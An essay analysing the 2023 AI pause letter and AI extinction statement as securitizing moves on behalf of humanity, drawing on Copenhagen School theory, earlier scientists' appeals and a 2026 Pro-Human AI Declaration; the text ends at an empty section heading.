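# The 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement as securitizing moves on behalf of humanity

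## The two texts of 2023 and what a securitizing move is

In the spring of 2023 two organisations published short public warnings about artificial intelligence, and many of the field's best-known figures signed them. The first, the pause letter, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The second, the extinction statement, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

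Scholars of international relations call a public claim of this kind a securitizing move, meaning a claim that something valued faces a threat to its survival and that unusual measures must follow. The term comes from securitization theory, which researchers in Copenhagen developed in the 1990s, mostly with states and their governments in mind. The theory lets us ask what the organisers were trying to bring about by publishing, and whether they succeeded, without first judging how dangerous AI is.

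### The pause letter

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from enormous quantities of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. It was more capable than any model the public had used before. The pause letter is dated 22 March, eight days later. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The institute's president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

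The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for an immediate pause of at least six months, at every AI lab, in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter argued that the labs had become "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand or reliably control. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules and submit to independent audits. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It did not call for a halt to AI research in general.

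The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but the public first saw it a week later. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported it for *Fortune* early on 29 March. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* gives the same date for the signature of Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the founder of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), somebody shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and malicious users added the names of people who had never signed. The Institute then tightened its checks. It still dates the letter to 22 March, and its executive director marked the first anniversary on that day in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

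The Institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. Everyone else first saw the letter as a finished document, when the Institute asked them to sign it. A signature therefore shows that a person was willing to support the text publicly, but it doesn't show much about which of its claims persuaded them. The Institute conceded in its FAQs that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter.

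The reported number of signatures on the pause letter varies by date and, to a degree, by source. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on the first day. The Future of Life Institute's PDF of 5 May 2023 gives 27,565. A year after publication Aguirre wrote of more than 30,000, and by August 2026 the counter on the Institute's page showed 31,810. Nearly nine in ten of those signatures had arrived within about five weeks of the public release. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the motives of experts who signed, reports over 50,000 signatures in fewer than two months, which is hard to reconcile with the Institute's count unless that figure includes signatures the Institute had not yet checked.

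### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI, released the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single sentence, which he thought could draw a broader consensus than a longer letter. Each additional clause in an open letter is another thing that possible signatories might object to.

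The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence. In it, the signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they rank this danger with other "societal-scale risks", giving pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The German broadcaster DW remarked in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* that the signatories had not identified the risks, their severity, any remedy or anybody responsible for one. The remark is fair except on severity, since the comparison with nuclear war conveys the scale well enough.

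Hundreds of people signed in time for the release, including more than 100 professors of AI and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety checked signatories more carefully than the Institute had. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it verified them by email or through personal contact.

The Center gave two aims for the sentence in a short preamble on its website. It said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and it wanted to open up that discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took such risks seriously. Common knowledge is a stronger condition than agreement. Ten researchers may each worry in private and assume that the other nine do not. Once all ten have signed the same public sentence, each knows where the others stand, and each knows that the others know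 it too. The Center was therefore trying to change a situation by publishing, much more than to inform anyone of a new fact. Securitization theorists look at security claims in much the same way.

### Security as something speakers do

For most of the twentieth century, security scholars studied how states defend themselves against armed attack. In the 1980s, many wanted to widen the agenda to include the environment, poverty or human rights. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver objected that both agendas assumed security is a condition out in the world and that more of it is always better. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he proposed treating security as a speech act instead.

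The term "speech act" comes from the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people sometimes do things by speaking. A couple who say "I do" at their wedding are getting married, not describing a marriage. Wæver's own examples are placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship. Wæver argued that officials also perform an act when they use the word "security". A state representative who calls a development a security problem moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Calling it a security problem is itself the act, whether or not the development is a real threat.

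Wæver developed the idea with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the standard statement of the theory. Other scholars call the group the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where it worked. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out the book's small set of terms, with page references.

The *referent object* is the thing that a speaker presents as threatened and worth protecting. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde write that it must have "a legitimate claim to survival". It is usually a state, but the book distinguishes five sectors of security (military, political, economic, societal and environmental), and outside the military sector the referent object may be an industry, a religious community, a species or the climate. Buzan and Wæver later used the word *macrosecuritization*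 for claims made above the level of the state, such as those on behalf of humanity.

The *securitizing actor* is the person or body that makes the claim. Ministers and generals usually fill this role, because people expect them to know about dangers and tend to believe what they say.

An *existential threat* is a danger to the referent object's survival, which is much narrower than harm. Wæver's test for a state was whether the challenge determines if the state is "to be or not to be". The speaker therefore claims priority for the threat, which the 1998 book puts in the speaker's own voice: "If we do not tackle this problem, everything else will be irrelevant". On this reasoning, schools, wages and taxes can wait because there will be no schools or wages if the threat prevails.

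*Extraordinary measures* are actions outside the ordinary rules and bargaining of politics, which the speaker justifies by pointing to the threat. A government might suspend civil rights or go to war. *Securitization versus sovereignty?*, a study of how leaders in Canada and the United States spoke about COVID-19, quotes a definition from the Copenhagen authors in which the actor seeks endorsement for measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind".

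The *audience*, finally, is the people who must accept the move for it to succeed. It may be the general public or a much smaller circle of political, military or economic elites. Later theorists have argued most about who counts as the audience and how to tell whether they have accepted the move.

The Copenhagen School places public issues on a scale from non-political to political to securitized. Governments do not deal with non-political issues, and there is little public debate about them. Political issues are handled under normal procedures, in which officials make policy and spend money and opponents argue back. Securitized issues are handled outside those procedures. Critical Legal Thinking illustrates the difference by comparing traffic accidents with terrorism. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year, yet road deaths remain a matter of ordinary policy, while governments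 since September 2001 have presented terrorism as an exceptional threat and used it to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war. A campaigner who wants lower speed limits is doing politics, however many deaths are at stake. To make a securitizing move, the campaigner would have to argue that the nation's survival depended on the issue and that normal procedures were no longer adequate.

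### A move and its success

Anyone can make the claim, but the Copenhagen authors call it only a securitizing move until the relevant audience accepts it, at which point it becomes a securitization. *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students from E-International Relations, defines acceptance as both agreeing about the nature of the threat and supporting extraordinary measures. An audience that agrees about the threat but opposes the measures has only partly accepted the move.

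Elsewhere the 1998 book sets a higher bar. Floyd's *Extraordinary or ordinary measures* cites a passage that requires an existential threat, emergency action, and effects on relations between states or other units that come from breaking free of rules. On that reading, agreement without exceptional action is not enough. Meeting either standard does not depend on whether the measures avert the danger. Floyd reports that scholars have grown uneasy with the higher bar because people who make security claims in liberal democracies do not always resort to exceptional policies. Suppose a public comes to believe a danger is mortal and supports drastic steps, but its government responds with an ordinary bill that takes two years to pass. Securitization has occurred by the first standard but not by the second, under which the outcome would count as a more intense form of ordinary politics.

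Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also named three "facilitating conditions" that make acceptance more likely. It helps if the claim follows the familiar pattern of threat, point of no return and way out, if the speaker holds a position of authority, and if the danger is easy to present as a threat, as tanks at a border are. Stritzel (2007) finds these attempts at a fuller theory vague in places and inconsistent with one another, and the conditions do work better as a checklist than as a way to predict acceptance.

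Wæver argues that a speaker who invokes security raises the stakes and risks some of their own authority. His main example of a failed move is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades, communist governments had been able to shut down unwelcome change by declaring it a threat to order. In 1989 this stopped working, which Wæver attributes to the ruling circles, where nobody was willing to make the declaration. Speakers whose alarm has no effect may find it harder to raise another.

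### A lockdown, part by part

On the evening of 23 March 2020, the British Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, ordered the country indoors in a televised address. *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (Johnson, 2020) contains every element of the theory.

Johnson is the securitizing actor, and he speaks with the authority of his office. He names the threat in his first sentence, calling the coronavirus "the biggest threat this country has faced for decades". He then describes a point of no return, saying that without a huge national effort there would come a moment when "no health service in the world could possibly cope". The way out he gives is an instruction to the public, "you must stay at home".

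The measures were far outside the normal rules of British life. People could leave home only for basic shopping, one form of exercise a day, medical or care needs, and essential travel to work. Shops selling non-essential goods, libraries and places of worship closed immediately. Weddings and public gatherings of more than two people who did not live together stopped. The police could issue fines. Johnson acknowledged that no prime minister would want to do this, justified it by the "moment of national emergency", and promised to review the restrictions after three weeks.

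The referent object is the least clear-cut part. Johnson begins with "this country", moves on to the National Health Service and its capacity to cope, and ends with the many thousands of lives that staying at home would save. Only the health service comes close to facing an existential threat in Wæver's strict sense, since the British state was not about to collapse. Even a textbook case therefore fits the definition loosely, and it would be unreasonable to hold other securitizing moves to a stricter standard.

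The audience was the public, whom Johnson described as "directly enlisted" in the fight. The rules needed public acceptance because no police force could keep a whole population indoors against its will. YouGov's *Two thirds of Britons say it's going to be easy to follow* (2020) reports a poll of 2,788 adults in Great Britain on 24 March, in which 93% supported the new rules and 76% of all respondents supported them "strongly". With a threat, an extraordinary remedy and overwhelming assent by the next day, this looks like securitization by any standard.

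The speech may not be what produced the assent. Kirk and McDonald (2021), in *The Politics of Exceptionalism*, compared how the leaders of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand justified emergency measures in the last two weeks of March 2020. They found that the British public may well have wanted stricter measures before the government did. About 200 scientists had already signed an open letter demanding tighter restrictions. In a poll shortly before the first emergency bill, only 44% of Britons were satisfied with the government's handling of the outbreak, and during the lockdown 51% still thought the response was not firm enough. Kirk and McDonald conclude that ministers may have adopted the language of threat and war to catch up with what people already wanted.

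New Zealand poses a different problem for the theory, because its government took extraordinary measures without the kind of speech that is supposed to make them possible. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a national lockdown when the country had 102 Covid-19 cases and no deaths. Her main lockdown statements do not contain the word "threat". She spoke of managing a risk, a milder framing that theorists usually associate with regulation.

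Kirk and McDonald studied three countries over two weeks, which is too little to establish causation, and they examined leaders' words far more closely than citizens' views. Their cases still show that support found after a securitizing move may have existed before it. A poll taken after an open letter or a prime minister's broadcast therefore cannot show on its own that the letter or broadcast created the support.

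Johnson was announcing lockdown rules that his own government would enforce. Unlike him, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had no power to enforce what their 2023 texts called for, and could only try to persuade those who did.

### Real dangers and false ones

Securitization theorists study what a speaker does by calling something a threat, and they leave the question of whether the danger exists to people who know about it. Describing a warning as a securitizing move therefore does not accuse the speaker of exaggerating. Kirk and McDonald note that a disease can become a security issue even if its link to national security is not valid. An accurate warning can also be a securitizing move, as Johnson's address was when the virus he described was killing people. It would have been the same kind of move if he had been wrong about the virus.

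The theory's founders were less neutral about the consequences. Wæver pointed out that the powerful can easily use security claims for their own purposes, since they also decide what counts as a threat. He summed up his preference as "less security, more politics", meaning that it is better, in general, to bring an issue back to where people can argue about it. Not all theorists agree. Critical Legal Thinking cites critics who hold that the climate crisis is grave enough to deserve securitization, and Kirk and McDonald mention others who think that an extreme threat may even make it a moral duty. For those critics, it matters whether the danger is real, because securitizing an issue displaces some ordinary politics, which may be worth doing for a real and mortal threat but not for an imaginary one.

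## Humanity as the thing said to be threatened

In his lockdown address, Boris Johnson spoke of protecting the UK, its health service and many thousands of British lives. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety wanted to protect something much larger. The Future of Life Institute named several things at once in the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety never stated whose extinction it meant.

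### What the two texts name

The Future of Life Institute follows the pause letter's opening demand with a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asks whether "we" should let machines fill "our information channels" with propaganda; automate all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones"; develop nonhuman minds that might come to outsmart and "replace us"; or risk losing control of "our civilization". Later, in a list of institutions it wants built, the Institute mentions democracy as something it expects AI to disrupt.

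Not all of the things the letter presents as at risk face an existential threat in Wæver's sense. If nonhuman minds replaced us, humanity would be gone. A civilization that lost control of its own affairs might survive in some form, though not one most of its members would choose. A society without jobs would be very different, and whether it was worse would depend a good deal on who owned the machines. The word "extinction" appears nowhere in the letter, and "existential" appears only in the titles of works the Institute cites and the names of some signatories' organisations. On a strict reading, the letter contains one clear claim about the survival of humanity, or two if we count the loss of control, alongside several serious political complaints.

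The mixture of concerns let people worried about propaganda and people worried about replacement sign the same letter, but it did not satisfy everyone whose concerns it included. The first work cited in the Institute's footnotes is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, co-written by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that none of that paper's concerns was about AI becoming too powerful. Bender responded to the letter by denying that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was about to.

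The 22-word extinction statement, by contrast, does not contain the words "human" or "humanity", and extinction can in principle happen to any species. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes human extinction the only natural reading, and the Center for AI Safety's press release removes any remaining doubt. It quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, on the possibility that future AIs "could pose a threat to human existence", and cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. However, the signatories signed only the statement, not the press release.

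Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, also read the extinction statement as a securitizing move on behalf of humanity. They analysed 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. Humanity was the referent object in most of the technical and scientific texts, while the government texts usually concerned national security. It was also the referent object in news articles that rejected talk of catastrophe but still treated humanity as exposed to AI's "real" risks. The sample is small and the researchers chose it themselves, but it suggests that AI experts already commonly spoke for humanity outside the two campaigns.

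### Security claims above the level of the state

The Copenhagen School explained why securitizing claims on behalf of humanity tend to fare badly. Its early work concentrated on what it called the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. This level lies above individual people and below the international system as a whole. The school expected most securitization to happen there, because states can easily present each other as threats, while a speaker who wants to protect individuals or the whole world has trouble finding an audience.

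Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, suggested that the school had overlooked macrosecuritization, which occurs above the middle level, when one overarching threat organises many smaller security claims. In the Cold War, the clearest example, a government in Seoul, Bonn or Havana could present a local quarrel as one front in a worldwide struggle, and its allies would treat the quarrel as their own.

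Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report Buzan and Wæver's view that states and civilizations last better as referent objects than humanity does. They suggest this may be because states and civilizations face a more clearly defined "other", which strengthens their sense of who they are. Each Cold War bloc could define itself against the other, an advantage that an appeal on behalf of everyone lacks.

Humanity also has nobody to act for it. When a minister declares the nation in danger, listeners know which government will respond and which parliament can object, but a warning that humanity is in danger reaches citizens of nearly two hundred states, who must each hope that other governments will act too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that, without a global political authority, a macrosecuritization of AI depends on agreement among the major powers. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*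 (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, argues along similar lines that the urge to treat AI as a security matter is worldwide but that each government acts on it through its own institutions.

AI could be an exception to the first of these difficulties. Nuclear weapons have no aims of their own, but the pause letter describes minds that might "outnumber" us, as a rival population might. If such minds existed, they would be outsiders to humanity. In 2023 they did not exist, and the only opponents the Institute could point to were the "unelected tech leaders" in charge of the labs, who are also part of humanity.

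### Two earlier appeals by scientists

Scientists had made appeals of this kind before, the best known in 1955. In December 1954 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", about the likely effects of nuclear war. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought an authoritative statement of scientific opinion on the subject would be a modest but crucial first step. Albert Einstein agreed to sign one but died a few months before its release in London in July 1955. It had eleven signatories, most of them Nobel laureates.

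Russell and Einstein (1955) explicitly made humanity the referent object of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. They wrote as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt", and promised to avoid any word that would appeal to one group more than another. They asked readers to set aside, if they could, the struggle between Communism and anti-Communism, which in Buzan and Wæver's terms meant giving up one macrosecuritization for another.

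The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 acknowledged that the word "mankind" "feels vague and abstract", and that people hardly grasp that the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. It tried to make the danger concrete by describing destroyed cities, radioactive dust falling on fishermen, and a slow death by disease for the majority. Neither 2023 text is as concrete. The pause letter does not mention grandchildren, and the extinction statement does not describe how AI would cause extinction.

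The manifesto's eleven signatories had agreed to speak as human beings, but its three footnotes show that they could not leave their nations and blocs entirely behind. Russell and Einstein had written that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and Communist, added that everyone must agree to these limitations and that they must serve everyone's interests. Hermann Muller, an American geneticist, wanted any renunciation of nuclear weapons to come with a balanced reduction of all armaments. Both notes read like precautions against the other side gaining an advantage.

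The manifesto attracted worldwide attention, and scientists accepted its securitizing move. Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) credits the manifesto with leading directly to a 1957 conference of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, from which a lasting international organisation grew. Governments did not accept the move. The manifesto's resolution had urged them to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle all their disputes peacefully. They did not do this, and the world's stock of nuclear weapons kept growing until the mid-1980s.

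*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) is a history of how the atomic bomb came to stay. A summary of the paper, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, notes that when scientists invented nuclear weapons, people disagreed about whether these endangered the future of all humanity or called for extraordinary measures. It suggests the same may be true of AI. If so, warnings about threats to humanity are hard to time, because the danger is easiest to avert before anyone has built the technology, when the fewest people believe the danger is real.

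The second precedent is the Doomsday Clock, which has appeared on the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* since 1947. Its hands stand closer to midnight when the scientists judge the world to be closer to catastrophe. *A Timely Prophet* (Vuori, 2010) treats each change to the clock as a move with a global referent object. Moving the hands forward is a securitizing move, and moving them back is a desecuritizing one, a claim that the emergency has eased and people can return to more normal politics.

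Rachel Bronson, who ran the Bulletin and signed the pause letter, made the case for the clock in Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*. She said large existential issues are overwhelming and science can be off-putting, whereas the clock is simple and blunt and gives people something to talk about. The clock appealed to feeling, whereas the scientists' arguments appealed to reason, and Vuori more cautiously doubts that an image could securitize a danger by itself unless institutions already treated it as a security matter. The clock may therefore help with the shortage of audience that the Copenhagen School described, but it can do little about the missing authority. Its first editors did not speak only for humanity, since they described the clock as expressing the state of mind of people who feared for their own lives and their children's, for their country's security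 and for the survival of civilization.

Some of the Doomsday Clock's audience has tired of it after nearly eighty years. Critics in DT Next's *Mobilising fear* argue that a permanent state of high alert may dull people's perception of risk, and that leaders can exploit it to justify a politics of urgency and fear. The Bulletin can move the clock's hands back when matters improve, but the Center for AI Safety cannot similarly soften its warning without withdrawing its one-sentence extinction statement.

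The Center's comparison with nuclear war also has a precedent. Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, studied how climate change rose rapidly up the international agenda between 1979 and 1988. In 1988 scientists described it as a threat "second only to a global nuclear war". Allan argues that they made the future look more uncertain that year by presenting climate change as a security threat, whereas the usual explanation for its rise is that scientists reduced uncertainty until governments could see where their interests lay. Scientists seem to use nuclear war as the standard comparison for dangers to everybody, probably because it is the one such danger that governments already treat as exceptional.

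### Existential security and the objection to it

In *Existential security* (2020), the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears tried to turn appeals like these into a policy framework. He began with two frameworks that governments already had: national security, which protects the state, and human security, which protects individual people, typically from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears thought neither could cope with human-made threats that could end civilization or the species. The national framework could even make such threats worse, since a state that arms itself for its own safety adds to the danger for everyone else. He therefore proposed a third framework, existential security, with humankind as its referent object.

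For Sears, a threat to humanity must be severe enough to cause at least the collapse of civilization, with extinction as the worst case. Both 2023 texts meet this threshold. The pause letter, which warns of losing control of "our civilization", is at the lower end, and the extinction statement is at the top. Sears's framework describes what the two organisations did whether or not they had read his work.

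The most probing criticism of Sears's proposal came from people close to the field. Hobson and Corry (2023) published their reply, *Existential security*, in the same journal a few months after the extinction statement. Tom Hobson worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose executive director had signed the pause letter. Hobson and Corry credit Sears with making explicit what others in the field had assumed, but question whether the logic of state security applies unchanged to the species.

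Anyone who names humanity as the thing to protect also decides who belongs to it, and people who decided this in the past excluded others, classing them with nature as "savages". Speaking of one humanity also overlooks that some people produce extreme risks and others bear more of the consequences.

Hobson and Corry also worry about power, because whoever decides what humanity needs acquires something like the position of a sovereign. They fear that "a hegemonic set of interests" could end up "posing as humanity", and that existential security will become the work of a global elite acting through existing hierarchies. They see precedent for this in the violence committed in the name of humanity and civilization, which they call "a bad track record".

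They also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is imminent and has a fairly direct cause, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain. If every condition that might lead to catastrophe counts as a security matter, there is no obvious limit on what a government may guard against. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 essay on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future technology may make it easy to destroy civilization. They see it as leading towards global surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

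Hobson and Corry were writing about Sears and his field, so how far their objection applies to the pause letter and the extinction statement depends on the wording of those texts. The Institute did anticipate part of the objection by insisting that decisions about replacing us must not be left to unelected tech leaders, but it then proposed that the labs and "independent experts" write the safety rules. The letter also shifts from using "we" for the signatories, in "we call on all AI labs", to using it for everybody, in "we must ask ourselves". The signatories thus come to speak as the whole human race, which is close to what Hobson and Corry were worried about. Their fear of total surveillance fits less well, because the letter proposes tracking powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power, not ordinary people.

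The extinction statement is one short sentence with no "we" in it, so it is hard to argue that it draws the boundaries of humanity in the wrong place. Its signatories did tell the whole world what its priorities should be, and they included the heads of companies building the AI systems concerned. The worry about power therefore applies more to who signed the statement than to what it says.

The oldest defense of speaking for humanity is in the 1955 manifesto, where Russell and Einstein wrote of the danger, "All, equally, are in peril". Extinction is the one harm that nobody can pass on to someone else, so a speaker who invokes it does not conceal an unequal outcome. This seems right, but only for extinction. A collapse of civilization, or the end of paid work, would hit some people much harder than others, so the objection still has force against the pause letter's longer list of dangers.

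Others accept that securitizing humanity is dangerous and do it anyway. *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a Cambridge colleague, allows that securitization can justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies, but holds that it may be necessary to bring about international cooperation. The conference abstract *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival* (2025) argues that nuclear deterrence is itself a securitizing move, made on behalf of states, a point Hobson and Corry say little about. Refusing to securitize humanity therefore leaves a rival securitization in place, although the abstract concedes that establishing existential security would bring significant costs and a securitization risk of its own. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that governments which neglect humanity's survival also undermine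 national security, whose core aim is survival. On that view, every state already shares humanity's interest, and no elite needs to impose it.

These replies come mostly from writers on nuclear weapons, and they are strongest on that subject because nobody disputes that the warheads exist or what they would do. In 2023, experts openly disagreed about the danger that AI poses to the species. Someone who doubts that danger will naturally pay more attention to who gains from the claim.

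### Whether "humanity" includes digital successors

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and historian of existential risk, has questioned what longtermists mean by "humanity". Longtermism is the view that securing a good future for the vast numbers of people who may yet live is among our most important moral duties, and several supporters of the pause letter held it. In Popular Science, Torres argued that longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in all areas, as a saviour that would carry humanity to its destiny, then became afraid when companies tried to build it. Torres has argued elsewhere that many longtermists use "humanity" to include digital beings who might one day descend from us. Someone who uses the word this way could work hard to prevent "human extinction" and still accept a future with no biological humans.

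This has some textual basis. Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk, as Hobson and Corry quote it, refers to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and does not mention human beings. If every human died and a flourishing civilization of machines carried on, intelligent life would not have gone extinct by the letter of this definition, because the machines would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. The Institute cites Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the pause letter's first footnote.

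The wording of the pause letter, however, suggests that "us" excludes nonhuman minds, since the Institute lists among the dangers the development of "nonhuman minds" that might replace "us". A sceptic could reply that the Institute only asks whether we should develop such minds and objects only to who decides, so an elected government might approve our replacement. On that literal reading, though, the Institute would also have left open whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, and nobody supposes that it was undecided about that.

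In another, more telling footnote, the Institute gives examples of technologies that society has already paused, including human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, research that makes viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. People hoping to redesign the species would be unlikely to choose these examples. The list also fits poorly with the claim, which Popular Science attributes to critics, that longtermism has historical roots in the eugenics movement.

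The extinction statement does not mention humans, so its wording cannot settle what counts as humanity. Hendrycks's phrase in the press release, "human existence", is narrower than Bostrom's definition, but it shows only what the Center meant. Some signatories may well have had a broader notion of humanity in mind. That would help explain their motives but matters little to the securitizing move, because an audience can only accept or reject the claim it hears. Someone who read the statement in a newspaper in May 2023 would have thought of people dying.

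### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Three years after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute helped to produce a text that leaves far less room for this kind of doubt. A coalition of faith groups, unions, conservative and progressive organisations and AI researchers wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The Institute announced it on 4 March. It has a preamble and 33 principles, and its website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories.

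The preamble describes a "race to replace" humans, and one principle would prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support. These passages concern survival, but most of the principles protect other things. Under these, humans should remain in charge and be able to switch powerful systems off, companies should not exploit children's emotional attachments, and AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith communities or local ties. People could lose all of this without anyone dying. The Copenhagen School would place much of it in its societal sector, in which a community fears for its identity and way of life more than for its physical existence.

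The coalition also gave humanity the opponent that it lacked in Buzan and Wæver's account. The declaration's preamble condemns "an influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace the species. In the press release *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute calling the movement "an immune response" to Silicon Valley. The Institute's PDF of the declaration ends with a link, apparently as an example of the fringe, to "The Merge", a blog post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, foresaw humans and machines combining. Altman could be seen as a defender of humanity when he signed the extinction statement in 2023, but the declaration seems to treat him as a danger to it.

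The declaration opposes legal personhood for AI systems and opposes designing systems that would deserve it. This excludes digital successors from the "humanity" it defends, and someone who thinks an AI could matter morally will see that as the kind of boundary-drawing Hobson and Corry warned about. The declaration answers their question of who decides better than the pause letter does. Decisions about AI's role in transforming society would require "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree".

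The humanity said to be threatened is now described in noticeably American terms. The race to replace is said to endanger "national security", among other things. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a supporter whom Hardin quotes, praised the principles as good for "the American worker", and the coalition tested them on 1,004 likely voters in the United States. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition page run by the international campaign group Ekō, presents the same text to a worldwide public with the more familiar demand that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out".

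Defining "humanity" also invites everyone to add to the definition. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement, which calls work "an essential element of human dignity". In the PDF, all the signatories agree only with the spirit of the principles, and only the Future of Life Institute signs the preamble. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, could therefore endorse the same defence of humanity without first agreeing on what a good human life contains.

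## The urgency claimed and the measures asked for

To make a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, a speaker must claim that humanity is under threat, that time is short, and that the usual rules are inadequate. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute claimed that time was short and, with some hedging, that the usual rules were inadequate. The Center for AI Safety made neither claim explicitly, so the extinction statement is harder to classify.

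### Six months and a moratorium

In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute twice told the labs to pause "immediately". To show that the moment had come, it cited OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast their computing power grew. The Institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." This was shrewd because it left OpenAI only the timing to dispute.

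The letter does not identify a point of no return. When Boris Johnson ordered the lockdown, he described a moment at which no health service in the world could cope. The Institute described a race already out of control, but did not say when it would be too late to pause. Six months was the proposed length of the pause, not an estimate of the time left.

The Future of Life Institute's FAQs help to explain why the proposed pause was six months long. The Institute conceded that the safety work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and said the pause could channel political will towards it. It also assured readers who feared foreign competition that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. A pause of that length makes sense as an opening offer to companies, but it is an odd response to a danger that might end civilization.

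The words "at least" left room for a pause longer than six months. The Institute wanted developers to build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", and it wanted safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. The supporting footnote cites a much weaker principle from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". Under the stricter standard, the pause could have lasted many years, since the Institute itself held that nobody could understand or predict these systems.

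Most of the measures in the letter are ordinary. A handful of companies could have paused their own work without breaking any rule or waiting for a government to act. The letter also asks for audits, certification, legal liability, public research money and a specialist regulator, all of which governments already use for aircraft and medicines. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say a rule requiring developers to report on the training of large models belongs to normal politics, because the pharmaceutical and aviation industries already live with similar rules. They think a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. The Institute's request for "oversight and tracking" of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power falls somewhere near the line between these two cases, and which side it falls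 on depends on how much control goes with the tracking.

The moratorium is the only measure that could be extraordinary. Governments often suspend dangerous activities, for example by grounding a type of aircraft, but they do so under powers that a legislature has already given them. In March 2023, few governments had a law written to stop a company from training a model. A parliament could have passed one through its normal procedures, though the law's content would have been unusual. But the Institute wanted governments to step in if the labs could not agree "quickly", and parliaments rarely legislate quickly. To act sooner, ministers would have had to stretch existing powers or claim new ones.

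The pause letter therefore counts as a securitizing move, though a restrained one. It describes a threat to survival, claims urgency and, as a fallback, proposes a measure that might break the ordinary rules. The Institute wanted the emergency step mainly to give ordinary regulation time to catch up.

### Why the extinction statement has no remedy

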